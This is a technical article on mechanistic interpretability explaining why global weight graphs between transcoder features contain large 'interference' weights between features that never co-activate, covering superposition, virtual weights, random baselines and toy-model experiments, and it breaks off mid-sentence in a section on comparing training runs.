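# Interference connections between features that never fire together in global weight graphs

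## Features, transcoders and the fixed weights between them

Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain how neural networks compute their outputs in terms of internal parts that a person can understand. In a language model, researchers often treat *features* as those parts. Features are units that are active on few pieces of text and often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Polish surnames or the names of games. Part of one feature's influence on another is the same whatever text the model is processing. A *global weight graph* records this fixed influence, with a node for every feature and a numerical weight on every connection.

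Such a graph can be informative. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al., 2025) found that features which lead a model to write a number ending in 5 take input from features for adding 6 and 9, or 7 and 8. But it also found that, among the connections of a sample of features in an 18-layer research model, 18L, a significant proportion of the very largest positive weights joined two features that were never active on the same token in about 150 million tokens of text. These weights had no effect on whether their target features were active on that text, even though their size suggests an important mechanism.

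Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, trained a smaller network, a one-layer transformer, and examined how it completes ACETYLCHOLINE, the name of a neurotransmitter. The right continuation after the token "IN" is "E", but the largest direct weight from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text. This weight connects an input token to an output token rather than two features, but it passes through the same narrow vector, which is where the interference arises.

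### The residual stream and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one vector for each token position. This vector is the *residual stream*. Each layer of a transformer, the usual architecture of language models, adds to the stream in two steps. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, and then a multilayer perceptron (MLP) works on each position separately. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two steps for layer $l$ as

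$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \text{attention output}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}).$$

Both steps add to the vector rather than replace it, so at any depth it is the sum of the token's embedding (its starting vector) and everything earlier layers have added.

Features correspond to directions in this space. A space of $d$ dimensions holds at most $d$ directions at right angles to one another, but a model may have use for many more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) gave small networks five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the networks kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. The networks stored extra features in overlapping directions, an arrangement called *superposition*, when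 the features were sparse, meaning that each was zero on most inputs.

Superposition causes interference. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), explains that a readout along one feature's direction also picks up any overlapping features that are nonzero on the same input. An activation function can reduce the resulting error, even when two features share a single dimension. As the features become sparser, a decoder with a ReLU (which turns negative numbers into zero) comes closer to recovering both, whereas every purely linear decoder leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained.

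### Transcoders

MLP neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things, which makes them poor nodes for a graph. A *transcoder* takes the MLP's place. It is a wider network with one hidden layer, and its training rewards it for reproducing the MLP's output from the MLP's input while keeping few hidden units active. Those hidden units are the features. For feature $i$, with the stream $x$ as input,

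$$u_i = e_i \cdot x + b_i, \qquad a_i = \text{ReLU}(u_i) = \max(0, u_i),$$

and the transcoder's output is the sum of $a_i d_i$ over all features, plus a constant vector. The *encoder vector* $e_i$ is the direction the feature reads from the stream, $b_i$ is a learned bias, and $u_i$ is the *pre-activation*. The *decoder vector* $d_i$ is the direction the feature writes, in proportion to its activation $a_i$. Dunefsky and colleagues looked at 50 random features of a transcoder for Pythia-410M, a model with 410 million parameters, without knowing which features came from the transcoder and which from an older method. They found an interpretable pattern in 41 of the 50.

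Ameisen and colleagues changed two things. In place of ReLU they used *JumpReLU*, which has a learned threshold $\theta$:

$$\text{JumpReLU}(u) = u \ \text{ if } u > \theta, \ \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}.$$

A feature of a *cross-layer transcoder* (CLT) can write to more than one layer. It has one encoder vector, at its own layer, and a separate decoder vector for the MLP output of that layer and of each later one. CLTs are designed this way because models often repeat a computation from layer to layer. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders gave a path of seven Copenhagen features in a row, which the CLT collapsed into features of layer 1. The largest CLT for 18L had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token.

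### From two vectors to one weight

Take a source feature $s$ and a target feature $t$ in a later layer, at the same token position. The target's pre-activation is $e_t \cdot x + b_t$. The stream $x$ is a sum, and one of its terms is $a_s d_s$, which the source added. The source's share of the target's pre-activation is therefore

$$e_t \cdot (a_s d_s) = a_s \, (d_s \cdot e_t).$$

The activation $a_s$ changes from token to token, but the inner product $V_{st} = d_s \cdot e_t$ is fixed once training ends. This inner product is the *virtual weight* of a per-layer transcoder.

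A CLT feature writes several times before the target reads. If the source sits in layer $\ell_s$ and the target in layer $\ell_t$, all the writes in between count together:

$$V_{st} = \Big( \sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} d_s^{\,\ell} \Big) \cdot e_t .$$

Whatever the source writes at the target's own layer or later arrives too late.

A weight can connect two features that have nothing to do with each other. Suppose the stream has three dimensions and a feature for board games has the decoder vector $(2, 1, 0)$. Two features in a later layer read the stream: one for talk of playing, with encoder vector $(0.8, 0.6, 0)$, and one for tax forms, with encoder vector $(0.6, 0, 0.8)$. The weight from the board game feature to the playing feature is $2 \times 0.8 + 1 \times 0.6 = 2.2$. Its weight to the tax feature is $2 \times 0.6 = 1.2$, although the two are unrelated, because the board game decoder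 and the tax encoder both use the first coordinate. Some overlap of this kind is unavoidable when many features share three coordinates. The example does not show how large such weights are in a real model.

On a token where the board-game feature has activation 3, it adds 6.6 to the playing feature's pre-activation and 3.6 to the tax feature's. If the tax feature has a threshold of 5 and nothing else raises its pre-activation, it stays at zero. So the board-game and tax features might never be active together anywhere in a corpus.

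In a CLT version of this example, the board-game feature is in layer 1 and both targets are in layer 4. The feature writes $(1, 0, 0)$ in layer 1, $(0.5, 0.5, 0)$ in each of layers 2 and 3, and $(0, 0, 3)$ in layer 4. The writes of layers 1 to 3 add up to $(2, 1, 0)$, so the weights are 2.2 and 1.2 as before. If the tax feature were in layer 5 instead, the layer 4 write would count too. The sum would then be $(2, 1, 3)$ and the tax feature's weight would be $2 \times 0.6 + 3 \times 0.8 = 3.6$, well above the meaningful weight of 2.2.

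The weights are fixed only up to a scale, because most transformers normalise the residual stream before each layer by an amount that depends on the token. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026), which uses the same product for image models, treats normalisation as a linear scaling and ignores the rest of its effect. Ameisen and colleagues freeze the normalisation divisor at its value on the prompt. All direct inputs to one target on one token share that divisor, so it changes their size but not their order. The one-layer model of Turner and colleagues has no normalisation, so its products are exact.

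Fixed weights can still be informative. Dunefsky and colleagues took one feature in GPT2-small and multiplied its encoder vector by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are endings of European, mostly Polish, surnames. *Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) reports that many strong weights between features match the connections that appear when the model processes relevant text, but that it can be difficult to tell these weights from noise.

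### Weights, attributions and the three routes between features

In the example, 2.2 and 1.2 are weights, while 6.6 and 3.6 are *attributions*, which are the source's activation times its weight to the target. The weight between two features is fixed, but the attribution is computed separately for each token and is zero whenever the source is inactive, however large the weight.

Ameisen and colleagues distinguish three routes by which a source can influence a target. On the direct route, the source's output stays in the residual stream at its own position until the target reads it. On the attention route, one or more attention heads transform the output and carry it, usually to a later position, where the target reads it. On the indirect route, the source changes the activity of another feature, which then acts on the target.

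The basic virtual weight covers only the direct route. A similar product can be built for the attention route by placing the heads' matrices between the decoder and encoder vectors, but its contribution on a prompt depends on how strongly each head attends from one position to the other, which varies with context. A near-zero weight in a global weight graph therefore doesn't show that two features are unrelated. The fact that they are never active on the same token doesn't show this either, because a feature on one word can act through attention on a feature several words later.

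### Unused connections and interference connections

Two features *co-activate* when both are active on the same token. Ameisen and colleagues call the weight between two features *unused* if the features never co-activated in a given sample of text. The term is relative to the sample, because the features may co-activate in a larger or different one.

An *interference connection* is something else. Turner and colleagues define interference weights as linear interactions, through the low-dimensional residual stream, that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's behaviour. That is a judgement about function, and co-activation counts cannot settle it. (Other formal definitions exist; this one turns on how removing a weight changes the model's loss, its error in predicting text.)

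A connection can be unused without being interference. If a strong negative weight keeps the target off whenever the source is active, the two features never fire together because of that weight. Conversely, an interference connection can be used. One feature in the one-layer model responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest output weights are to tokens in Arabic script. Those weights act whenever the feature is active, and they either have almost no effect on the predictions or make them worse. Turner and colleagues also concede that the earlier work suggested unused weights were interference without giving further evidence.

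### Weight superposition

One might hope that better features would make stray weights disappear. A note by Chris Olah in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023) gives a reason to doubt it. Suppose that a network with room for everything would have an ideal weight $W^*_{ij}$ from each feature $i$ in one layer to each feature $j$ in the next. The real network must fit all of these into one small matrix, using the directions $p_i$ and $q_j$ in which it stores the features. Anyone who then reads the weight from $i$ to $j$ back out of that matrix gets

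$$\sum_{k,l} W^*_{kl} \, (p_k \cdot p_i)(q_l \cdot q_j).$$

If every direction has length 1, the term with $k = i$ and $l = j$ is the ideal weight. All the other terms are leakage from other pairs, and they vanish only if the directions do not overlap. Suppose the ideal weight from feature $i$ is 0 to feature $j$ and 5 to another feature $l$, whose direction overlaps with that of $j$ by 0.3. The actual weight from $i$ to $j$ is then 1.5. When features overlap, the weights between them must overlap too, which is called *weight superposition*.

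The formula is a first approximation. Olah noted in 2023 that leakage between weights sometimes seems to help, whereas interference between features always appears harmful. In *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) doubted that the stored weights simply add together. For example, two features that both need doubling can lie in opposite directions along one dimension, and a single weight of 2 then doubles both.

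The main conclusion holds despite these doubts because it depends only on the residual stream being narrow. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026), which tests a method for ranking weights, makes the same point that finding features free of superposition does not solve the problem of interference weights. The one-layer model has a 256-dimensional residual stream and 2.9 million parameters, but about 331 million virtual weights between tokens, positions, features and outputs. Nearly 17 million of these connect its 4,096 features to its 4,096 output tokens, and each is an inner product of two vectors with 256 entries. Training cannot set so many weights independently, so some will be large only because others had to be.

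Elhage and colleagues suggested in 2022 that real networks may be noisy simulations of much larger, sparser ones. Their toy network compresses its features with a matrix $W$ and restores them with the transpose $W^T$. The 2025 note by Olah and colleagues treats the product $W^T W$ as a table of virtual weights between features. Restoring the features perfectly would require ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so any nonzero weight off the diagonal is interference.

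### Why Anthropic turned to single prompts

Olah and colleagues state that avoiding interference weights was their primary motivation for studying *attribution graphs*, the central method of *Circuit Tracing*. An attribution graph describes one prompt. Its nodes include only the features active on that prompt, and its edges are attributions that cover both the direct route and the route through attention. An inactive source contributes nothing and an inactive target does not appear, so the direct route cannot connect two features that never fire together on the prompt's tokens. The researcher has on the order of a hundred features per token to examine, whereas the global graph has millions.

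The method loses generality. Dunefsky and colleagues describe a hypothetical experiment on a single input which shows that a feature for Polish surnames helps to activate a later feature. The experiment doesn't show whether English surnames would also help to activate the later feature, or whether the later feature is inactive on some inputs where the Polish surname feature is active. Answering these questions from the network itself requires returning to the weights that apply to every input, which include interference.

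## Why unrelated features end up with large weights

The virtual weight $d_s \cdot e_t$ depends only on the lengths of the decoder and encoder vectors and on the angle $\varphi_{st}$ between them:

$$V_{st} = \lVert d_s \rVert \, \lVert e_t \rVert \cos\varphi_{st}.$$

Two unrelated features can have a large weight between them because their vectors are long or happen to point in similar or opposite directions. Chance alone produces some alignment. Training then changes which features overlap, and much of the overlap ends up between features that never occur together.

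### Overlap between random directions

If we draw two vectors of length 1 at random in a space of $d$ dimensions, we can rotate the space so that the first vector lies along the first axis. Their inner product is then the first coordinate of the second vector. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so its mean is 0. The squares of the second vector's $d$ coordinates add up to 1 and all have the same distribution, so each square averages $1/d$. The standard deviation of the inner product is therefore $1/\sqrt{d}$.

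The overlap between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.0625 in 256 dimensions, the width of the one-layer model's residual stream, and 0.0156 in 4,096 dimensions. The distribution is close to normal in spaces this large, so about 5% of pairs lie more than two standard deviations from zero and roughly one in 16,000 lies more than four away. In 256 dimensions, four standard deviations is an overlap of 0.25. An overlap beyond that is rare for any one pair, but a global graph has so many pairs that accidental weights of this size can outnumber real ones.

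These figures scale with the product of the two vectors' lengths. With a decoder vector of length 3 and an encoder vector of length 2, the standard deviation in 256 dimensions rises from 0.0625 to 0.375. In a CLT, the decoder length is the length of the summed decoder vectors. If a feature writes a vector of length 1 in each of nine layers, the sum has a length of about 3 when the nine directions are unrelated and 9 when they are identical. An early feature can have much larger accidental weights to late targets than to nearby ones because the sum includes more decoder vectors.

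The lengths of a feature's encoder and decoder vectors are also partly arbitrary. Halving the encoder vector, bias and threshold while doubling the decoder vector halves the feature's activations but leaves its output and the model's behavior exactly the same. It also doubles every weight leaving the feature.

A better arrangement of directions cannot remove the overlap. For $n$ vectors of length 1 in $d$ dimensions, where $n$ exceeds $d$, Shi and colleagues give a lower bound on the sum of the squared inner products over all ordered pairs:

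$$\sum_{i \ne j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 \ \ge\ \frac{n(n-d)}{d}.$$

Dividing by the $n(n-1)$ pairs gives a mean squared overlap of at least $(n-d)/\big(d(n-1)\big)$, which is close to $1/d$ when there are many more features than dimensions. For 4,096 features in 256 dimensions, the root mean square overlap is at least 0.0605. Random directions give 0.0625, which is close to the minimum, so training can substantially reduce the overlap of some pairs only by increasing the overlap of others.

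This bound compares one set of vectors with itself, whereas a virtual weight joins a decoder vector to an encoder vector. The same argument applies if each of $n$ sources has a weight of exactly 1 to its own intended target. The weights between these sources and targets form an $n \times n$ matrix with the intended weights on the diagonal. The matrix has rank at most $d$ because every weight passes through the $d$-dimensional stream, and its diagonal sums to $n$, so the squares of its entries sum to at least $n^2/d$. The intended weights contribute $n$ to that sum, which leaves at least $n(n-d)/d$ for the unintended ones, the same as before.

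### What an overlap costs in training

The toy network of Elhage and colleagues shows which pairs can overlap cheaply. Its input $x$ lists the values of the features, each between 0 and 1, and training rewards it for reproducing them as

$$x' = \text{ReLU}(W^T W x + b).$$

The weight from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is $V = W_i \cdot W_j$, where $W_i$ is the direction in which the network stores feature $i$. Suppose only $i$ is active, with value $a$. The network's output for $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(Va + b)$, where $b$ is now the bias of $j$. The correct output is 0, so the squared error is

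$$\text{ReLU}(Va + b)^2.$$

The error is zero whenever $Va \le -b$. If the bias is zero or negative, every negative weight meets this condition, and a small positive weight does too if the bias is negative enough. Only a larger positive weight makes $j$ appear present when it is absent. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) treats positive inner products as the harmful kind because spurious activations become more likely as the product grows.

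When both features have the value 1, the output for $j$ is $\text{ReLU}(\lVert W_j \rVert^2 + V + b)$ and should be 1. With $b = -0.2$ and $\lVert W_j \rVert^2 = 1.2$, the network outputs exactly 1 for $j$ when $j$ alone is active with the value 1. (Elhage and colleagues found that their networks lengthen feature vectors to make up for a negative bias.) These values give the following squared errors on $j$.

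| Weight $V$ from $i$ to $j$ | Only $i$ active | Both active |
|---|---|---|
| −0.9 | 0 | 0.81 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| 0.15 | 0 | 0.0225 |
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.09 | 0.25 |

If $i$ and $j$ never occur together, the last column never applies. A weight of −0.9 then adds nothing to the loss, although it would almost erase $j$ in a pair that did occur together. Training doesn't move such a weight back towards zero either, because the ReLU's gradient is zero wherever its output is zero, so inputs with only $i$ active contribute no gradient to the weight through the output for $j$. The weight takes whatever value results from fitting the two directions in among all the others.

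Small cases show how networks use this freedom. Five equally important sparse features in two dimensions form a regular pentagon. Neighbouring features overlap by 0.31 and the rest by −0.81, so the larger overlaps are negative. The squares add up to 7.5, the lower bound for five vectors in a plane. Three features can sit 120 degrees apart, with a weight of −0.5 between each pair. Shi and colleagues point out that a ReLU then recovers any one of them perfectly when it is active alone. When all three are equally active, their vectors cancel and the network cannot distinguish the input from a blank one. Two features in opposite directions share one dimension with a weight of −1, the most negative value possible for vectors of length 1.

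The network has limited freedom on the positive side because a negative bias also weakens genuine signals. In the example above, the network outputs 0.4 for $j$ when its true value is 0.5, and outputs zero when the true value is below about 0.17. Positive overlaps can also add up. Two sources with weights of 0.15 are each harmless, but together at full strength they raise the output for $j$ to 0.1.

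Olah and colleagues may have seen an effect of this limit in a toy network they trained to convergence on features that were each active on 0.1% of inputs. The interference weights formed no clean geometric pattern, but they appeared to have an upper limit. The cost formula would put such a limit near $-b$, since no activation in the toy network exceeds 1.

The condition restricts the product $Va$, not $V$ alone, and transcoder activations have no common scale, so a large positive weight can still satisfy it. For example, a weight of 5 from a source whose activation never exceeds 0.03 contributes at most 0.15. A JumpReLU threshold and negative inputs from other features can allow larger contributions without the target firing. The condition is therefore compatible with the finding in 18L that many of the very largest *positive* weights were unused.

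### One feature present, or both

*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) calls the two situations in the table *alternating interference*, when one feature is present and the other is absent, and *simultaneous interference*, when both are present.

An activation function can handle alternating interference fairly easily, because it has to pass the strong signal of a present feature and block the weak signal that leaks from another. Simultaneous interference is harder to remove, because the network's output for feature A must be the same whether or not B adds to A's signal, and there must be no output for A when only B is present.

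Alternating and simultaneous interference also depend differently on how common the features are. If each feature is active independently on a fraction $p$ of inputs, exactly one is active on a fraction $2p(1-p)$ and both on a fraction $p^2$. These fractions are 1.98% and 0.01% at $p = 1\%$, and about 0.2% and 0.0001% at $p = 0.1\%$. Making the features ten times rarer cuts alternating interference by a factor of about ten and simultaneous interference by a factor of a hundred.

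The benefit of representing a feature is also proportional to $p$, so making features rarer barely changes the balance between this benefit and alternating interference, but it makes simultaneous interference negligible. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that simultaneous interference largely determines whether a model stores features in superposition.

Features that exclude each other are the limiting case because they can never interfere while both are active. Language has many such features. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given word, so a feature for "social security" and a feature for "prime factors" never fire on the same token. Gurnee and colleagues examined seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found early-layer neurons that each responded to many unrelated phrases. Large input weights combined with strongly negative biases were also most common in the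 early layers. Based on the cost formula, we would expect this combination where a network filters out positive overlap, but weights and biases might vary with depth for other reasons.

Toy experiments show how co-occurrence affects which features overlap. Elhage and colleagues stored 20 features in ten dimensions, in two sets of ten whose members were always active together. Features in the same set ended up almost at right angles, so nearly all the overlap was between features in different sets. If the right angles were exact, the root mean square overlap between the sets would be 0.32, compared with 0.23 if the same total were spread evenly over all pairs.

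In their 2025 note, Olah and colleagues made two sets of 100 features mutually exclusive. Each input activated two features chosen at random from one set, with values between 0 and 1, and none from the other. Any given pair within a set was active together on only one in 4,950 of that set's inputs. Yet weights between the sets varied more than weights within them and included very large negative values. Olah and colleagues describe the whole note as very preliminary and ask readers to hold its claims with low confidence. The direction of the effect agrees with the cost formula and the earlier experiment, but a toy network cannot show how large the effect is in a language model.

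### Overlap that follows the data

Work from 2026 suggests that the overlap between two features depends on more detailed statistics of real text, in addition to chance and whether the features occur together.

Sparse autoencoders, which resemble transcoders but reconstruct their own input, provide some evidence. *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* (Costa and Tolooshams, 2026) defines the effective interference between two features as the overlap of their decoder vectors, multiplied by how often the features co-activate and by the average product of their activations when they do. It is therefore zero for features that never co-activate, however much their directions overlap. Costa and Tolooshams trained autoencoders with 16,384 features on the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. During training, the total squared overlap rose while the squared effective interference fell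 from an early peak, so training had separated the features that were active together without separating the whole set. If the directions started out random, as is usual, the average overlap also ended up above the $1/\sqrt{d}$ estimate.

Costa and Tolooshams also looked at the products of encoder and decoder vectors, which are closer to virtual weights. When the encoder and decoder vectors were free to differ, pairs of features with strong co-activation tended to have decoder vectors that overlapped positively, but the product of one feature's encoder vector and the other's decoder vector was almost zero. These products are between features of a single autoencoder. In a global weight graph, the two vectors usually come from different layers and, with per-layer transcoders, from separately trained networks, so the products may not be as small.

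Overlap between related features can even help a network. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained the toy network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs from Wikipedia. "December" added to the network's signal for "Christmas", which often appears in the same block. The effect was strongest for words too rare to be given much capacity of their own. Given "Beatles" alone, the network recovered almost none of the word's signal, but in ordinary blocks, which also contained the band members' surnames and other related words, it recovered more than half of the variance. Other words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the blocks that contained "Beatles", and a ReLU with a negative bias mostly kept the network from reconstructing the word in similar blocks that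 lacked it.

Prieto and colleagues explain this by the size of the weights. Storing every feature separately and filtering out the interference requires a vector of length about 1 for each feature, so the squared lengths add up to roughly the number of features. If the network stores only the main patterns of co-occurrence, the total is the number of dimensions, which is much smaller. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours shared directions. Both kinds of storage appeared in a network with 800 dimensions. A linear decoder could recover at least half of the variance of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear decoder.

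This matters for unused connections because a block of text is much longer than a token. Features for the words "December" and "Christmas" might never be active on the same token, leaving the connection between them unused, and still have a sizeable positive weight because the two words share a topic. How often this happens in transcoders is an open question. Prieto and colleagues found similar clusters of related words in a two-layer transformer, but they had trained it to predict which words had already appeared, a task that itself rewards keeping track of co-occurring words.

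*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes *incidental* interference from *structural* interference. Features for marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions incidentally, because the two subjects almost never come up together. Features for the days of the week might share dimensions structurally, because the model uses their order. You can't determine the kind of interference from the size of a weight. For example, the paper illustrates structural interference with features for "rock", "paper" and "scissors" placed at 120 degrees to one another, so that each pair has an inner product of −0.5. Three unrelated features packed into a plane to save space have the same inner products.

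The MLP that a transcoder imitates also shapes the directions of the transcoder's features. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) found that most of the transcoders it evaluated contain a cluster of features that closely match single neurons. The encoder and decoder vectors of each such feature both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 with the corresponding vectors of one neuron. Random directions in a residual stream with thousands of dimensions are almost never that similar. The weights between these features will therefore largely reflect how the model's neurons are arranged.

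### Choosing a random baseline

A common way to judge a weight is to compare it with the weights that random vectors of the same lengths would produce. This tests whether the two directions are unrelated, but real vectors can fail the test for reasons that have nothing to do with the pair.

Suppose every encoder and decoder vector has length 1 and a component of 0.3 along one common direction, and is otherwise random. The average inner product is then 0.09 instead of 0. In 4,096 dimensions this is almost six standard deviations of the random baseline, so nearly every connection in the graph would look significant. Or suppose the vectors of a 256-dimensional model all lie in the same 64 dimensions. The standard deviation is then 0.125, twice the naive estimate, which assumes the vectors are spread over all 256 dimensions. About 5% of unrelated pairs would pass a cutoff of 0.25, instead of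 the roughly one in 16,000 expected from the naive estimate.

A baseline built from the model's own vectors avoids both errors. One can compute the products of the source's decoder vector with the encoder vectors of many other features in the target's layer, then the products of the target's encoder vector with the decoder vectors of many other features in the source's layer. After correcting for differences in vector length, comparing the weight with these products shows how unusual it is for these two features. The baseline preserves any direction the vectors share and any concentration in a few dimensions. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) applies a similar principle to attention heads and neurons, testing each pair against its own null distribution, whereas an earlier analysis compared pooled scores with random subspaces.

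Even a good baseline only rules out chance, and overlap can exceed chance without being useful. Training can give unrelated features strongly negative weights just because they never occur together, and these weights would be larger in magnitude than chance would predict. A weight that chance could explain can still matter, since a target may depend on many small inputs. The baseline is therefore better for estimating how much of a graph chance could explain than for accepting or rejecting single connections. Large negative weights between features that never co-activate need particular care because the model may have packed two unrelated features into opposite directions or learned that one should suppress the other, and both can produce the same weight.

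## Why the largest weights are a poor guide

The obvious way to read a global weight graph is to sort a feature's connections by size and look at the largest. Some of these may be real, meaning the model relies on them, while others are accidental products of superposition. The ranking becomes less reliable as more accidental weights match the real ones in size, and the number that do depends on how many features the graph contains.

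### Counting the candidates

In the largest 18L CLT, only 88 of the 10 million features are active on an average token, so a typical target feature has fewer than 90 direct inputs on that token. It has more real inputs across all text, but probably still a tiny fraction of the 10 million features.

Possible connections far outnumber real ones. If the CLT's 17 layers have equal numbers of features, about 47 trillion pairs have a source in an earlier layer than the target. If each feature has 20 real inputs on average, the graph has 200 million real connections, or one in every 235,000 pairs. Doubling the number of features would double the real connections but quadruple the pairs, so the share of real connections would halve.

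Suppose a single target has 10 million candidate sources and the accidental weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a reason to expect this shape. A vector with random normal entries has an exactly normal inner product with any fixed vector, and rescaling the random vector to length 1 barely changes the shape of the distribution when there are many dimensions.

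On this assumption, about 317 accidental weights lie more than four standard deviations above zero, and about as many lie more than four below. The largest accidental weight would average about 5.3 standard deviations, slightly less than the 5.7 given by $\sqrt{2 \ln N}$, a standard estimate for the largest of $N$ normal values. A real connection with a weight of four standard deviations would rank around 318th among the positive weights, and one with a weight of three would rank below about 13,500 accidental weights.

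Weight superposition also adds leakage from other pairs to the real weights. Suppose the target has 20 real inputs, each with an intended weight of four standard deviations, and overlap shifts each weight by a random amount with a standard deviation of one. The table shows how many weights would pass different cutoffs on average.

| Cutoff (standard deviations) | Accidental weights above it | Real weights above it | Share that is real |
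|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 13,500 | 17 | 0.1% |
| 4 | 317 | 10 | 3% |
| 5 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 53% |
| 6 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 98% |

A stricter cutoff gives a more reliable list but misses most of the real connections. At five standard deviations, about half of the listed connections are real, but 17 of the 20 real inputs are missing. The other three each had an intended weight of four and passed the cutoff only because overlap increased their weights, so the list also exaggerates their strength.

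These illustrative figures assume the random baseline, and a real graph can be much worse. If one source in ten had a decoder vector twice as long as the others, about 11,300 accidental weights, rather than 317, would lie more than four standard deviations above zero, even with the standard deviation recalculated for the whole mixture. Nearly all of them would come from the long vectors. Dividing each weight by the lengths of its two vectors removes this particular distortion.

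Percentiles can mislead in a similar way. A target with 10 million candidate sources has about ten weights beyond the 99.9999th percentile even if all its connections are accidental.

Adding features increases the number of large accidental weights much more than it increases the size of the largest one. Going from 16,384 candidates to 10 million would raise the average largest accidental weight from about 4.0 standard deviations to 5.3, but it would raise the expected number above four standard deviations from 0.5 to 317.

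The same arithmetic may help explain why Ameisen and colleagues found that most connections were interpretable among features active on addition problems. In 18L, 2,931 features are prominent on two-digit addition. A target with that many candidate sources would have, on average, only about 0.09 accidental weights above four standard deviations. The smaller number of candidates is probably not the whole explanation, since features that serve the same task are also more likely to have real connections.

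### The "Say a game name" feature

One feature in 18L leads the model to write the name of a game. Ameisen and colleagues plotted this feature's largest positive and negative virtual weights in order of magnitude. Many of the connected features with the largest weights were hard to interpret or had no clear relation to games.

To check whether the CLT had failed to capture meaningful connections, Ameisen and colleagues ranked the connections again, using a score that multiplies each weight by the source's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to the target's activation. A pair that never co-activates scores zero, however large its weight. Many more of the top connections in the new list were interpretable. Two of the most interpretable features from the original list, another "Say a game name" feature and one for ultimate frisbee, remained, while many unrelated features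 dropped out.

The original list therefore contained useful connections, but their size did not distinguish them from the rest. The new list is weaker evidence about the weights than it may seem, because features that are active alongside a game feature often concern games, so a ranking by co-activation alone might also look sensible. Indeed, Ameisen and colleagues found that many connections with extremely small weights received high scores. The second game feature and the frisbee feature are more convincing because they ranked highly in both lists.

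This example also covers only one feature, and the researchers judged by eye which of its connections made sense. A connection between features that look unrelated could be real if one feature's label is too narrow. Toy models avoid this problem because their designers choose the correct connections in advance.

### Toy models with known answers

In a 2025 note, Olah and colleagues used two toy models to test whether a weight's size shows if it is real. The first network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions and learned to reproduce its input, with each feature active on 2% of inputs. Of its 10,000 virtual weights, only the 100 that connect a feature to itself are real, and each of these would ideally equal 1. They stopped training early because the resulting weights looked more like those of a language model. They then plotted a histogram of the weights, coloured by how much the loss changed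 when they removed each one.

All the real weights were clearly positive, so a cutoff would work fairly well here, as the random baseline predicts. Overlaps between random directions in 20 dimensions have a standard deviation of about 0.22, so a weight of 1 is about 4.5 standard deviations from zero. The 9,900 accidental weights form 4,950 equal pairs, because the weight between two features is the same in both directions. An overlap as large as 1 would almost never occur by chance among so few pairs.

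Olah and colleagues wanted a harder case, because real and accidental weights overlap for some features of language models. Their second network had to imitate a calculation with 128 inputs and 128 outputs:

$$y = \text{ReLU}(Ax + v),$$

where every entry of $v$ is −0.1. The matrix $A$ holds the ideal weights. It has eight blocks of 16 features along its diagonal and zeros everywhere else. Within the blocks, only about a tenth of the entries are nonzero, with values drawn evenly from between 0 and 1. Only about 205 of the 16,384 possible connections are therefore real. The network has to pass everything through 16 dimensions:

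$$h = W_{\text{down}}x, \qquad y' = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{up}}h + b).$$

This model's virtual weights are the entries of $W_{\text{up}}W_{\text{down}}$. This time the real and accidental weights overlapped in size, so no cutoff could separate them. The design makes this overlap more likely, because a tenth of the nonzero ideal weights are below 0.1 and the network has eight features per dimension, compared with five in the first model. Training also shrank real weights below their ideal values, which moved them further into the range of the accidental ones.

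The second model shows that sorting weights by size can fail even when the features are exactly right. It does not show how often this happens, because Olah and colleagues deliberately looked for a setting with strong overlap. They had trouble finding one that also gave informative differences between training runs, and they did not manage to keep both properties when they trained the network to convergence.

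*Matryoshka attribution* reports an independent attempt to rebuild the second model. The attempt reproduced the overlap reliably only when the design was changed to keep $W_{\text{down}}$ fixed and train the rest of the network, so the result depends somewhat on the details of training. In the rebuilt model, methods that used the effect of weights on the loss were far better at finding the real connections than a ranking by size. The network therefore contained information beyond the weights' magnitudes that could distinguish many real weights from accidental ones.

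### Comparing two training runs

Another way to look for accidental weights is to train the same network again from a different random starting point. The task determines the real weights, so they should come out similar in both runs. Accidental weights depend on how each network happened to arrange its features, so they should differ.

Olah and colleagues trained their first toy model twice and plotted each weight in one run against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both runs, while the accidental ones were unrelated between runs. With longer training, the real weights matched perfectly. The accidental weights formed a more regular pattern but still did not match.

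A simple model relates this agreement to the amount of noise. Suppose that each weight is the sum of a real part $r$, which is the same in both runs, and an accidental part $n$, which is independent between runs but equally variable in each. If $r$ and $n$ are also unrelated, the correlation between the two sets of weights is

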